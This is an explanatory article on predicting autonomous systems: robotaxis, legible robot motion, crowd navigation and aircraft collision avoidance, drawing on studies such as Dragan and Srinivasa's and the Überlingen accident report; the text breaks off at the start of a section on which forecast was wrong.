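# Predicting the behaviour of autonomous systems that operate among people, in the air, on land, at sea and on computer networks

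## What it means to predict an autonomous system

Predicting an autonomous system means saying in advance what a machine or program will do, or what its actions will lead to, when no person approves each action beforehand. Such systems include robots that work beside people, collision-avoidance equipment in aircraft, self-driving cars, uncrewed ships, trading algorithms, AI agents on computer networks and some weapons. Engineers need predictions to decide whether a system is fit for release, operators to know when to step in, and people nearby to keep out of its way. The methods come from control engineering, computer science, statistics and the study of how people work with machines.

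### Four predictors at one street corner

A minor accident in Los Angeles shows how many parties can be predicting at once. On the evening of 27 December 2024, a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, a driverless-car company, was turning right on a green light while a small delivery robot from the company Serve Robotics was on the crosswalk. According to Waymo's crash report in the files of NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, the robot was crossing against a steady red hand, stopped, and then set off again as the car turned. The front of the car hit the robot at 4 miles per hour, and nobody reported an injury. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), citing a Waymo spokesperson, adds that the car had braked hard before contact. The two accounts differ on whether the robot paused in a traffic lane or at the kerb, and on damage. Waymo told the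 regulator that both machines were damaged, while TechCrunch reported no damage.

Waymo's engineers had made their prediction before the car went into service. A developer sets the conditions under which its car may drive itself, and according to the crash report, the car was operating within them. The engineers could draw on the company's testing, but their prediction had to hold wherever and whenever the car drove, and they knew nothing about this particular robot.

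Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor had control of the robot at the time, as is the company's practice at intersections. The supervisor, who knew what the robot was about to do, had to guess what the car would do in the next few seconds.

A pedestrian has to predict what a vehicle will do without test data or a control link. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler would step onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop. He recorded more than a dozen times when the cars drove on. He predicted what each car would do from what he could see and what he remembered of earlier cars, and he could have been injured if he was wrong.

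The fourth predictor in Los Angeles was the robotaxi's software, which had to estimate where the delivery robot would go next. Waymo's spokesperson said that the software had correctly classed the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car adjusts its driving to the class of object nearby, taking more care around children and pedestrians, for example. Most inanimate objects that have stopped stay where they are, but the delivery robot stopped and then moved again. Neither account establishes whether the classification contributed to the collision.

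### Autonomous systems and mixed environments

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some time without a person approving each one. Engineers have no single agreed definition of autonomy, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The paper does find some consensus on three features: the system makes independent decisions towards a goal, people intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. An assembly-line robot lacks the third feature because the plant controls everything it meets. Engineers can therefore predict all of its behaviour, so the paper calls it automated rather than autonomous. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) puts the driverless underground train in the same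 class because it only executes a predetermined sequence of actions.

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, divide autonomous behaviour into five functions. Perception turns sensor readings into information about the surroundings. Reflection uses that information to build and update a model of the world. Goal management selects the goals relevant to the current situation, planning computes actions to reach them, and self-adaptation adjusts the goals and the planning over time through learning. Predicting the system requires accounting for all five. For example, a robotaxi can identify a delivery robot correctly but model its movement poorly, or model it well but plan badly.

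An autonomous system's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Engineers can learn more about a system before release if its policy already exists by then. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous spacecraft that follows a mission plan with predefined contingency branches. The craft may run for years without help, but its full policy exists before launch, so engineers can inspect and test it. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. It works out its course of action while it runs, so much of what engineers would want to inspect does not yet exist at release.

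A system can also be autonomous for only part of a journey. Serve's robot had a human supervisor at the crossing, so predicting its movements there partly meant predicting what the supervisor would do.

A mixed environment is one where people, autonomous systems and ordinary machines act at the same time and react to one another. Harel and colleagues show that such an environment quickly raises questions that no specification covers, even for a simple robot that parks cars. They ask whether the robot would notice a pet asleep under a parked vehicle, and what it would do if someone ran after it shouting.

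### Reliability, process and outcome

Predictability is how well a given observer, with given information and resources, can say in advance what a system will do or what will result. It differs from reliability, which is how seldom the system fails. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper for the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The ICRC treats reliability as a concern in all complex systems and predictability as a particular problem of autonomous ones.

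*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, across roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. Car A does worse as the road winds more, so a passenger who knows the route can tell fairly well whether to get in. Car B does worse as the fog thickens. The passenger needs to know about both the bends and the fog to predict how cars C and D will do. Neither feature explains in any simple way when cars E and F fail. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss that passengers can avoid car A's failures but not car F's.

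The ICRC distinguishes two further senses of "predictable" that people confuse. A system is predictable in the narrow sense if an observer knows the process by which it carries out its task, and in the broad sense if the observer knows the outcome that will result. Someone could know every rule in a robotaxi's software and still not know that a delivery robot would stop and restart in front of it tonight. The ICRC concludes that all autonomous systems are unpredictable to a degree in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger what they do, and that machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense as well. To make the consequences of using a system easier to foresee, it advises limits on the task, the environment, the area and the length of operation. Being able to foresee those consequences also matters for the legality of weapons.

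It is possible to predict what outcome a system will reach without knowing how it will get there. The passenger of car A needs only a record of past trips and a map. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies this idea by describing a forecaster that predicts success or failure directly from the circumstances of use, without examining the machine's inner workings.

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Alan Turing Institute in London, defines predictability as the degree to which someone can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers correct results as well as errors. A system with no design fault may, once in service, produce results that are formally correct but that nobody wanted. Even if those results follow logically from the way the system works, the report treats them as predictable only if someone could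 have foreseen them at the time of deployment. An explanation worked out after an accident therefore does not make the system predictable.

The meaning of "predictability" varies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat it as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety. They measure it by whether an AI agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. For example, an agent should complete about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. This definition covers the agent's predictions of its own success rather than a pedestrian's predictions of what a vehicle will do at a crosswalk. They value predictability because they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but without warning, a preference most engineers would share.

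### A measure of unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns the idea into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the unpredictability Q of a system in its setting is

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ], with the minimum taken over every p̂ in F_b.

V is the outcome of interest, such as 1 if the car arrives safely and 0 if it does not. The horizon h is how far ahead that outcome lies, which can range from close to zero for a single request to a chatbot to several years for a forecast about a technology. H is the history, up to the time of the forecast, of which tasks, systems and users came together, what the systems produced, and how things turned out. The forecast, p̂(V | H), is the probability a predictor assigns to each possible value of V given H. The lower-case v is the value that then occurs.

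S is a scoring rule that converts a forecast and a result into a loss. A common choice is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the result. E is the average over all the histories and results that may arise. F_b is the family of predictors that someone can build or run within a budget b, which may limit data, computing power, memory or time. The minimum, min, is over the predictors in that family, so Q is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve.

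Under this definition, unpredictability depends on both the system and the class of observers. Waymo's engineers and a pedestrian with two seconds to decide have different resources for predicting a car and different histories of observing it, so the same car has a different Q for each.

Some loss can remain however large the computing budget is. For example, a forecaster may know that an event has a probability of 0.7 and forecast 0.7 every time. The Brier loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it does not, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other constant forecast q does worse, because its average loss is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. The 0.21 comes from chance in the event itself, so more computing cannot remove it. A fully deterministic system has no such floor in principle,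 but an observer whose budget is too small to find the pattern will still face a high Q.

The other part of the loss shrinks as the forecaster gets more information. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports results by Burnell and colleagues from a competition in which software agents had to reach rewards in simulated arenas. For the same set of agents, a forecaster who always bet on the more common result had a Brier loss of 0.453. One who used the overall success rate as a probability got 0.248, and one who used each agent's own success rate got 0.176. A forecaster who also knew the size, distance and position of the reward got 0.154. One of the more accurate agents was much harder to predict than a weaker rival, which shows the contrast between reliability and predictability in measured results.

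Because the formula takes the minimum, it describes the best forecast that someone could make, and people often make worse ones. The same paper cites evidence that language models tend to err on questions that people rate as difficult, but that people make poor use of this when they try to spot the errors. Users still care about feeling able to predict a machine. In interviews for *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), most of 20 crowdworkers brought this up unprompted when researchers asked what "understanding an AI system" meant to them. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) warns that a user who cannot anticipate what automation will do next can only react to it, and in fast work may have no time to recover from the surprise.

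### The operating envelope

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because a forecaster who predicts failure every time is always right, and Q is zero. The same holds for a system that always succeeds. Predictability is therefore worth having only alongside good performance, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends that designers look for the best trade-off between the two.

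The Brier score has a further weakness where accidents are rare. It averages over all forecasts, so a good score is little evidence that a forecaster can foresee the accidents, which matter most. Suppose a car has an accident on one trip in 10,000, at random as far as anyone can tell. A forecaster who gives a 99.99% chance of safe arrival before every trip has an average loss of about 0.0001, which looks excellent, but never identifies which trip will end in an accident.

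The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system is predicted to behave acceptably. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls it the validity envelope and defines it as the largest set of conditions in which expected performance is at least a threshold ω and the forecast's average loss is at most a threshold σ. The limit on loss excludes conditions in which the system might do well but nobody can predict that with confidence. An envelope makes a fallible system usable because its owner can decline the cases outside it. In one study the paper describes, researchers trained a small model to predict when versions of the language model GPT-3 would fail at a data-cleaning task. Rejecting only the cases with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

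The corresponding term in the car industry is the operational design domain, meaning the conditions of place, weather, time of day and traffic for which the developer designed the automated driving. The Los Angeles robotaxi was within its domain when it hit the delivery robot. A domain is a forecast of where the system will work, and it can be wrong about conditions near its limits or well inside them. Leahy and colleagues point out that engineers still need methods to distinguish a system that has left its envelope from one whose model of its envelope was wrong from the start.

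### When the others react

To predict how an autonomous vehicle will behave in a street, engineers have to consider both the situations it will meet and how people will respond to it. Harel and colleagues list some of these situations, such as cyclists who weave between road and pavement, police officers who signal by hand, and badly marked diversions, and they note that many of them can occur together. Engineers cannot list every combination in advance. People may also change their behaviour around the vehicle. Pedestrians might give it more room than they give a human driver, or they might take advantage of it in ways they never would with a human driver. A model fitted to traffic from before the vehicle arrived captures neither response.

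A machine in such a setting needs forecasts that depend on its own choices. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), on the design of human-shaped robots, says a robot should predict both what people will do if it stays passive and how they would respond to each action it might take. When several parties do this at once, each forecast includes a guess about the others' forecasts. A machine's legibility, which is how quickly an observer can infer its goal from its movements, then affects how well everyone else predicts.

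Publishing a forecast, like making a movement, can change the thing being predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this performative prediction. The change can make the forecast wrong or make it come true. For instance, when a lender scores customers by computer, some rearrange their finances to suit the score, which then stops working.

In the extreme case, no correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which a forecaster publishes the probability F of many infections. If F is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections, so F should have been 0. If F is one half or less, the government does nothing and there are many infections, so F should have been 1. The forecaster can avoid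 this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both remain true whatever the government decides. These forecasts are structured like the robot's list of responses to its possible actions.

Laboratory evidence suggests that ordinary users also shift their behaviour towards what a machine predicts about them. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 101 people played five rounds of a game in which they could take or forgo a guaranteed reward, and an AI system always predicted that they would take it. The share who forwent it fell from round to round, so the same prediction appeared increasingly accurate. A developer who checks a forecast only against what people did after seeing it can mistake this effect for predictive skill. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes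 performative risk, a measure that accounts for this problem by scoring a model on the data that arise once it is in use. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) leaves open whether settings in which every participant is an AI agent will prove more or less predictable than human societies.

### Ways of predicting, and what a clean record proves

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property in every situation the model covers, including those no one has tested. Leahy and colleagues explain that for many complex systems, engineers cannot carry out such a proof on the system itself and have to work on a simplified version. The proof then depends on what the simplification kept and, in a mixed environment, on the behaviour model, which is the set of assumptions about how the other parties will act.

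Simulation tests the system, or a copy of it, in many artificial situations. It is useful when a real trial could hurt someone. However, it covers only the situations its builders generate, and simulated pedestrians are only as realistic as their programmers could make them.

Statistical forecasting fits a model to past cases and produces probabilities for new ones, as in the competition of software agents. The forecaster doesn't need a theory of why the system fails, but the new cases must resemble the old ones.

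Field records show what happened in real service, among people who reacted in their own ways, but they are available only after the system is deployed. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. They note that confirming it from road data would mean keeping an unverified system on the road for a long time.

Monitoring during operation checks whether the system meets its requirements. It shortens the prediction horizon to the present, where prediction is easiest. A monitor can detect that a car's brakes no longer slow it as sharply as they should, but it cannot by itself determine whether the car should brake earlier from then on, keep to less hazardous roads or stop altogether.

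Field records and test campaigns often contain no failures at all, and a short calculation gives the most that such a record can prove. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The zero-failure bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

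Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the highest failure rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with n trials without a failure. After 1,000 such trials, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead starts from a target error rate and calculates the number of trials needed for software that reads financial documents. To show an error rate below 0.1%, a tester needs about 2,995 cases without an error. If each hour of driving counts as one trial, demonstrating the required rate of one accident per million hours takes about three million hours without an accident.

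The derivation assumes that trials are independent and that p is constant, and both assumptions are hard to meet in a street. A thousand trips along the same dry road are not a thousand independent trials of what the car will do in rain, and a single software fault may go untriggered in all of them. The value of p may also change. If pedestrians learn that a robotaxi brakes for anyone who steps out, more of them will step out, and a failure-free record from its first months puts no bound on the failure rate after that.

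## Robots whose movements people must anticipate

Like pedestrians, people who share a table with a robot arm have to work out what the machine will do by watching it move, and they have a few seconds at most. Engineers can help by choosing how the arm moves, but they usually plan a motion only to reach its goal without hitting anything, which suits a robot that works alone. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that a robot with human collaborators needs motion planned around what those people will infer from it. Their paper began a series of experiments at Carnegie Mellon University.

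### From goal to path, and from path to goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches the path that an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. For example, when a robot reaches for one of several cups, someone who knows which cup it will pick up can guess the path of its hand, while someone who doesn't can guess the cup from the start of the movement. "Predictable" is narrower here than in the general definition, because the observer already knows the goal and only has to forecast the path.

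A robot's motion can be predictable, in that it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, without being legible, which requires making the goal clear early. Engineers had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting. People keep a diary in their everyday hand, as anyone who knows them would expect, and write more carefully when someone else has to read it. When a robot reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, an observer who knows the target expects a straight reach, but for much of its length that path could lead to either bottle. Swinging the hand out to the side, away from the other bottle, makes the goal clear early but is not what the observer expects.

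### A model of the observer

The mathematical model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function C gives each path a number, such as its length, and the most predictable path has the lowest C. Since a slightly longer path would not be surprising, the model makes a path's probability fall exponentially as C rises, in proportion to exp(−C).

Bayes' rule then turns expectations about paths into beliefs about goals. Suppose the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q. The probability that an observer gives to goal G is

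P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G).

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of any path from the start to G. P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to G before anything moved, and Z makes the probabilities of the goals add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the movement seen so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal therefore becomes more probable when the movement would be an efficient way to reach it.

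As an example, take path length as the cost and place goals A and B each 10 units from the start and about 2.9 units apart. The observer thinks them equally likely at first. The cost so far and the cost from the start are the same for both goals, so they cancel, and only the remaining distances matter. The robot is heading for A. After 5 units on the direct path, 5.0 units remain to A and 5.4 to B, so the observer gives A a probability of

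exp(−5.0) / (exp(−5.0) + exp(−5.4)) ≈ 60%.

The hand could instead travel 5.3 units in a straight line to a point 1.8 units to the side of the direct path, away from B, and then turn towards A. At the turn, it is 5.3 units from A and 6.5 from B, and the probability that A is the goal is about 77%. The whole path is 10.6 units long instead of 10. To an observer who already knew the goal, it is about 55% as probable as the direct path, since exp(−0.6) ≈ 0.55.

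The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

One choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the way, the weights then stand in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Those three moments are enough for a rough score in the example:

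| Share of path covered | Probability of A, direct path | Probability of A, bent path |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53% | 61% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 75% | 74% | 84% |
| Weighted average | 0.59 | 0.70 |

How much a robot gains from bending its path depends on the scene. The closer together the two goals are, the further the hand has to swing out to show which one it is reaching for. With three goals in a row, the direct path to the middle one is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for a neighbouring goal. Legibility can also conflict with caution around obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's computed examples, the most legible path passed nearer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that route distinguished the two goals.

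### What observers made of the two kinds of path

To test the model, the researchers filmed three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together: a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a person whose head they cropped out to hide the gaze. Each character reached along a direct path, which had the higher predictability score, and a bent path, which had the higher legibility score. The researchers recruited 432 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and discarded the answers of those who failed an attention check.

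Some participants drew the path they expected the character to take to a known goal, then watched a video and rated how well it matched from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the bent path. Others watched a video without knowing the goal and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew. Wrong guesses scored zero, and right guesses scored more the earlier they came. The bent path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Both differences between the paths were statistically significant but small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in each measure.

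The predictability result held for the dot. The researchers also count the human reach as support, although the printed p-value, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint. The prediction failed for HERB, as participants found the bent path at least as expected as the direct one. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different paths. One person thought its large hand would have to come round from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object as a prop. The model applied one idea of efficiency to everybody, but these observers did not share it.

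### How far to exaggerate

The legibility score does not limit how much a planner that maximises it can exaggerate the robot's movement. In a scene with two goals, and with the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa used in their calculations, swinging a little further from the wrong goal always raises the score, however strange the path becomes. The formula assumes that the observer keeps choosing between the two goals, but a real observer may decide that the robot is broken or is doing something else.

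Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how far the planner could exaggerate by putting a ceiling, β, on the cost of the path. They tested seven ceilings on the moving dot, with 297 usable responses in the journal account. Legibility rose with the ceiling up to β = 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the highest ceiling, 320, but it did not fall significantly. Viewers of the most exaggerated path either stopped the video almost at once to guess or waited until the end.

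A follow-up with 90 people tested the middle of the movement by showing only the first half of each path. Participants were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than with the direct path or at β = 320. At β = 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object, a possibility not included in the model. The upper limit of 40 applies only to that dot and scene, so an engineer would have to find a new limit for another robot.

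*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets an engineer choose how clearly a robot's motion reveals its goal, from deliberately ambiguous to as clear as possible, instead of producing only the most legible path. The method estimates the probability of each goal from the hand's distance to it and ignores speed. In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, the clearest setting performed about as well as an existing method for legible motion, and the robot always reached its block. The researchers scored the movements by formula and did not test them with human observers. Given the HERB results, a good score on a formula is weak evidence that people would read the motion as intended.

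### Making tea with a robot

Working beside a robot is very different from watching videos of one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Each participant did the task with predictable, legible and functional motion. The two models above generated the first two, and a standard planner that searches at random for any collision-free path generated the third.

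In the test order, the possible cups stood close together. Participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The time to finish the order did not differ significantly between the two kinds of motion. Video recordings showed that some people inferred the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. They did not yet trust their correct prediction enough to save time by acting on it.

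Functional motion did much worse on both measures, and some participants thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them. That comparison is less informative because the researchers generated a small set of functional paths and used the least legible one. They also gave all the movements the same duration, so the results do not include any extra time a robot with a fixed top speed would need for a longer path.

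Participants' ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (0.91). Afterwards, the motion that had been easiest to work with seemed to them the one they would have expected. When 16 other people judged videos without having to guess a cup, they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. Asking workers after a shift whether a robot moved as they expected may therefore measure how smoothly the work went, so a test of prediction has to collect their forecasts before the robot moves.

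### Predicting the rest of a plan

Many tasks, unlike reaching for a cup, consist of several actions whose order the robot can choose. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2016), Fisac and colleagues proposed that a robot should choose its first few actions so that a person who knows the overall task can guess the rest. Their measure, t-predictability, is the probability that an observer assigns to the remaining actions after seeing the first t. When t = 0, the observer must guess the whole plan before it starts.

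Suppose a robot has to collect three cups from a shelf, at positions −1, 0 and +1, and starts at 0. It can take the centre cup, then the left, then the right, travelling 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 units. It can also go left, centre, right, travelling 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 units. The plans are equally long, but the second is easier for a watching colleague to predict after the first cup. If the robot starts with the centre cup, left-then-right and right-then-left both take another 3 units, so the colleague can only guess between them with equal odds. If it starts with the left cup, centre-then-right takes 2 more units and right-then-centre takes 3. Weighting these two orders by exp(−remaining distance) gives the true plan a probability of about 73%. In this example, the robot becomes easier to work with without travelling any further.

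### Measures for robots outside the laboratory

In October 2026, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, proposed measures of predictability and legibility for robots in homes, hospitals and workplaces. Their legibility measure has the same form as the earlier score. For predictability, they take the average log-probability per step that a model of human expectations gives to the robot's path:

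M_pred = (1/N) × log p_H(path | goal, context),

where N is the number of steps and p_H is the model of what people expect.

The main change is the source of p_H. Pagliarani and colleagues want engineers to fit it to paths that people demonstrate or approve for the same task, instead of assuming that people share an idea of efficiency. Engineers would then refine it with records of when people stopped or corrected the robot, giving less weight to paths that tend to provoke an intervention. This addresses the problem HERB exposed, provided the people who supply the demonstrations resemble those who will meet the robot.

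Like an average Brier score, M_pred can hide the rare event that matters most. If every step of a path has a probability of 0.5, M_pred is −0.693. Replacing one step in a thousand with a lunge that has a probability of 0.001 lowers it only to about −0.699. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report rare and extreme behaviour as well, since one unexplained lunge may matter more to a person than many normal trials.

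The paper also considers lights, sounds, displays and gaze-like head movements. A patient may be unsure whether an assistive arm will hand over a cup or put it down, and a pause can mean that a robot is giving way, replanning or faulty. A signal can resolve this uncertainty if it comes early enough for the person to respond. The paper recommends that robots convey most of the information through their motion and use signals to clarify what remains ambiguous. If neither is enough, the robot should openly give way or ask. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own.

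### When the robot has to predict the people

In a 2004 paper on making automation a "team player", Klein and colleagues required people and machines in a team to be mutually predictable, meaning that each can anticipate the other well enough to plan its own part. The two halves of this requirement can conflict, because a robot that adapts to the person beside it may suit that person better but be harder to anticipate. Pagliarani and colleagues also describe this trade-off.

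For the robot's half, they propose that it calculate a cautious safety margin for each action it might take. The margin could be the clearance from people that the robot expects to keep in all but 5% of cases. The robot then picks an action with a positive margin. If no action has one, which may often happen in a crowd, it uses a fallback such as stopping.

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that predicts each person separately, as if nobody would react to it, can find no path it rates as safe, so it stands still or makes needless detours. One cause is growing uncertainty. The further ahead the robot forecasts, the larger the region where each person might be, until these regions cover the whole floor. Better forecasts would shrink the regions, but Trautman and Krause argued that a robot could freeze even with precise forecasts of each individual.

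For example, imagine that three people are walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each takes up 60 centimetres, which leaves 1.2 metres split into four gaps of 30 centimetres, too narrow for a robot 50 centimetres wide. The robot correctly predicts that all three would walk straight on if the corridor were empty. If it plans its route from that prediction, it finds no safe path. But people often make room for one another, and if two neighbours each move aside by 20 centimetres, they open a gap of 70 centimetres, which is wide enough for the robot.

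Joint prediction builds that behaviour into the forecast by treating the robot's path and everyone else's as one combined outcome. The robot starts with the probability of each person's path taken alone, then multiplies these probabilities by a term that is close to zero whenever two paths come too near each other. Outcomes in which everyone walks straight into the robot or somebody makes an enormous detour are therefore very improbable. It remains likely that the robot goes forward and two people shift a little. The robot then follows its own path in the most probable outcome.

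The method relies on an estimate of how much people will react, rather than assuming that they never do. If the robot overestimates their willingness to move, or if one of the three is looking at a phone, it will drive towards a gap that does not open, so it still needs a safety margin and a way to stop. The estimate can also go out of date if people learn that the machine always gives way, as pedestrians may with cautious cars.

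### Different observers and longer acquaintance

All the participants in these experiments were new to the robot and spent at most about an hour with it. People who work with the same machine every day might learn its habits, in which case the shape of its path would matter less. Dragan and Srinivasa tested this idea with brief training in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*. They showed 25 people videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. When asked to pick the path they expected from three options, participants chose HERB's actual path 62% of the time before the training and 77% after it. They did not improve for bottle positions that had not appeared in the training.

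The researchers repeated the test with a less natural motion, in which the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less than a person would. Accuracy rose from 34%, about chance, to 48%. Raising the number of examples from 13 to 21 or 29 did not improve it further. At least on this timescale, people did not learn to anticipate every motion, so the engineer's choice of path still mattered after training.

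In a further experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling sure that the arm would not hit them. After training, in which they saw how the robot moved, they stood about 7 inches closer. On average, they were then very near the true safe distance, but 8 of the 16 were inside it. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a less predictable robot might sometimes be safer because people would keep further away. This is a conjecture from a small sample, and the effect of training on standing too close was only marginally significant.

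Observers may also continue to differ after they have all seen the same robot. In the tea study, more extroverted participants were less likely to prefer legible motion, although it did not slow them in identifying the cup. The study had 18 participants and tested several personality traits, so this result could easily be chance.

None of these studies followed anyone for weeks. Pagliarani and colleagues call for studies that do, because over that time the effects of novelty fade and a person's expectations of a robot can become less accurate. An update may change the robot's learned behaviour, or its parts may wear while the user grows more confident with each uneventful day. Pagliarani and colleagues regard the user who trusts a robot too much after many routine handovers as the most important case, and a single-session study cannot include that user.

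## Collision avoidance between aircraft

Airline pilots can rarely watch another aircraft and adjust to its movements, as people beside a robot arm can, because two jets on crossing courses may close at more than 300 metres per second, often in the dark or in cloud. Pilots depend on air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart and, if that fails, on equipment that forecasts both flight paths and tells each crew how to move. Its designers have to predict the paths of the aircraft, which is fairly easy over half a minute, and how pilots will respond to its advice, which is harder.

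### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. The Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and the Boeing from Bergamo to Brussels. The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists 60 passengers and nine crew members on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing.

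Both aircraft had a working Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, explains how it works. A TCAS computer interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, extrapolates their paths and recalculates every second the time left until their closest approach. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory when about 48 seconds remain, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then have to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves.

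The investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory in both cockpits. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev crew begins to descend. In the same second, TCAS tells them to climb and tells the Boeing crew to descend. |
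| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio, but the controller does not hear it. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. They continue to descend. |
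| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Three seconds after the resolution advisory, a copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second message seemed to confirm the decision to descend, but it also wrongly placed the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

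The controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice the company had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual conflict alert. A delayed flight to another airport took up much of his attention. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him eleven times but could not get through.

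### Which forecast was wrong

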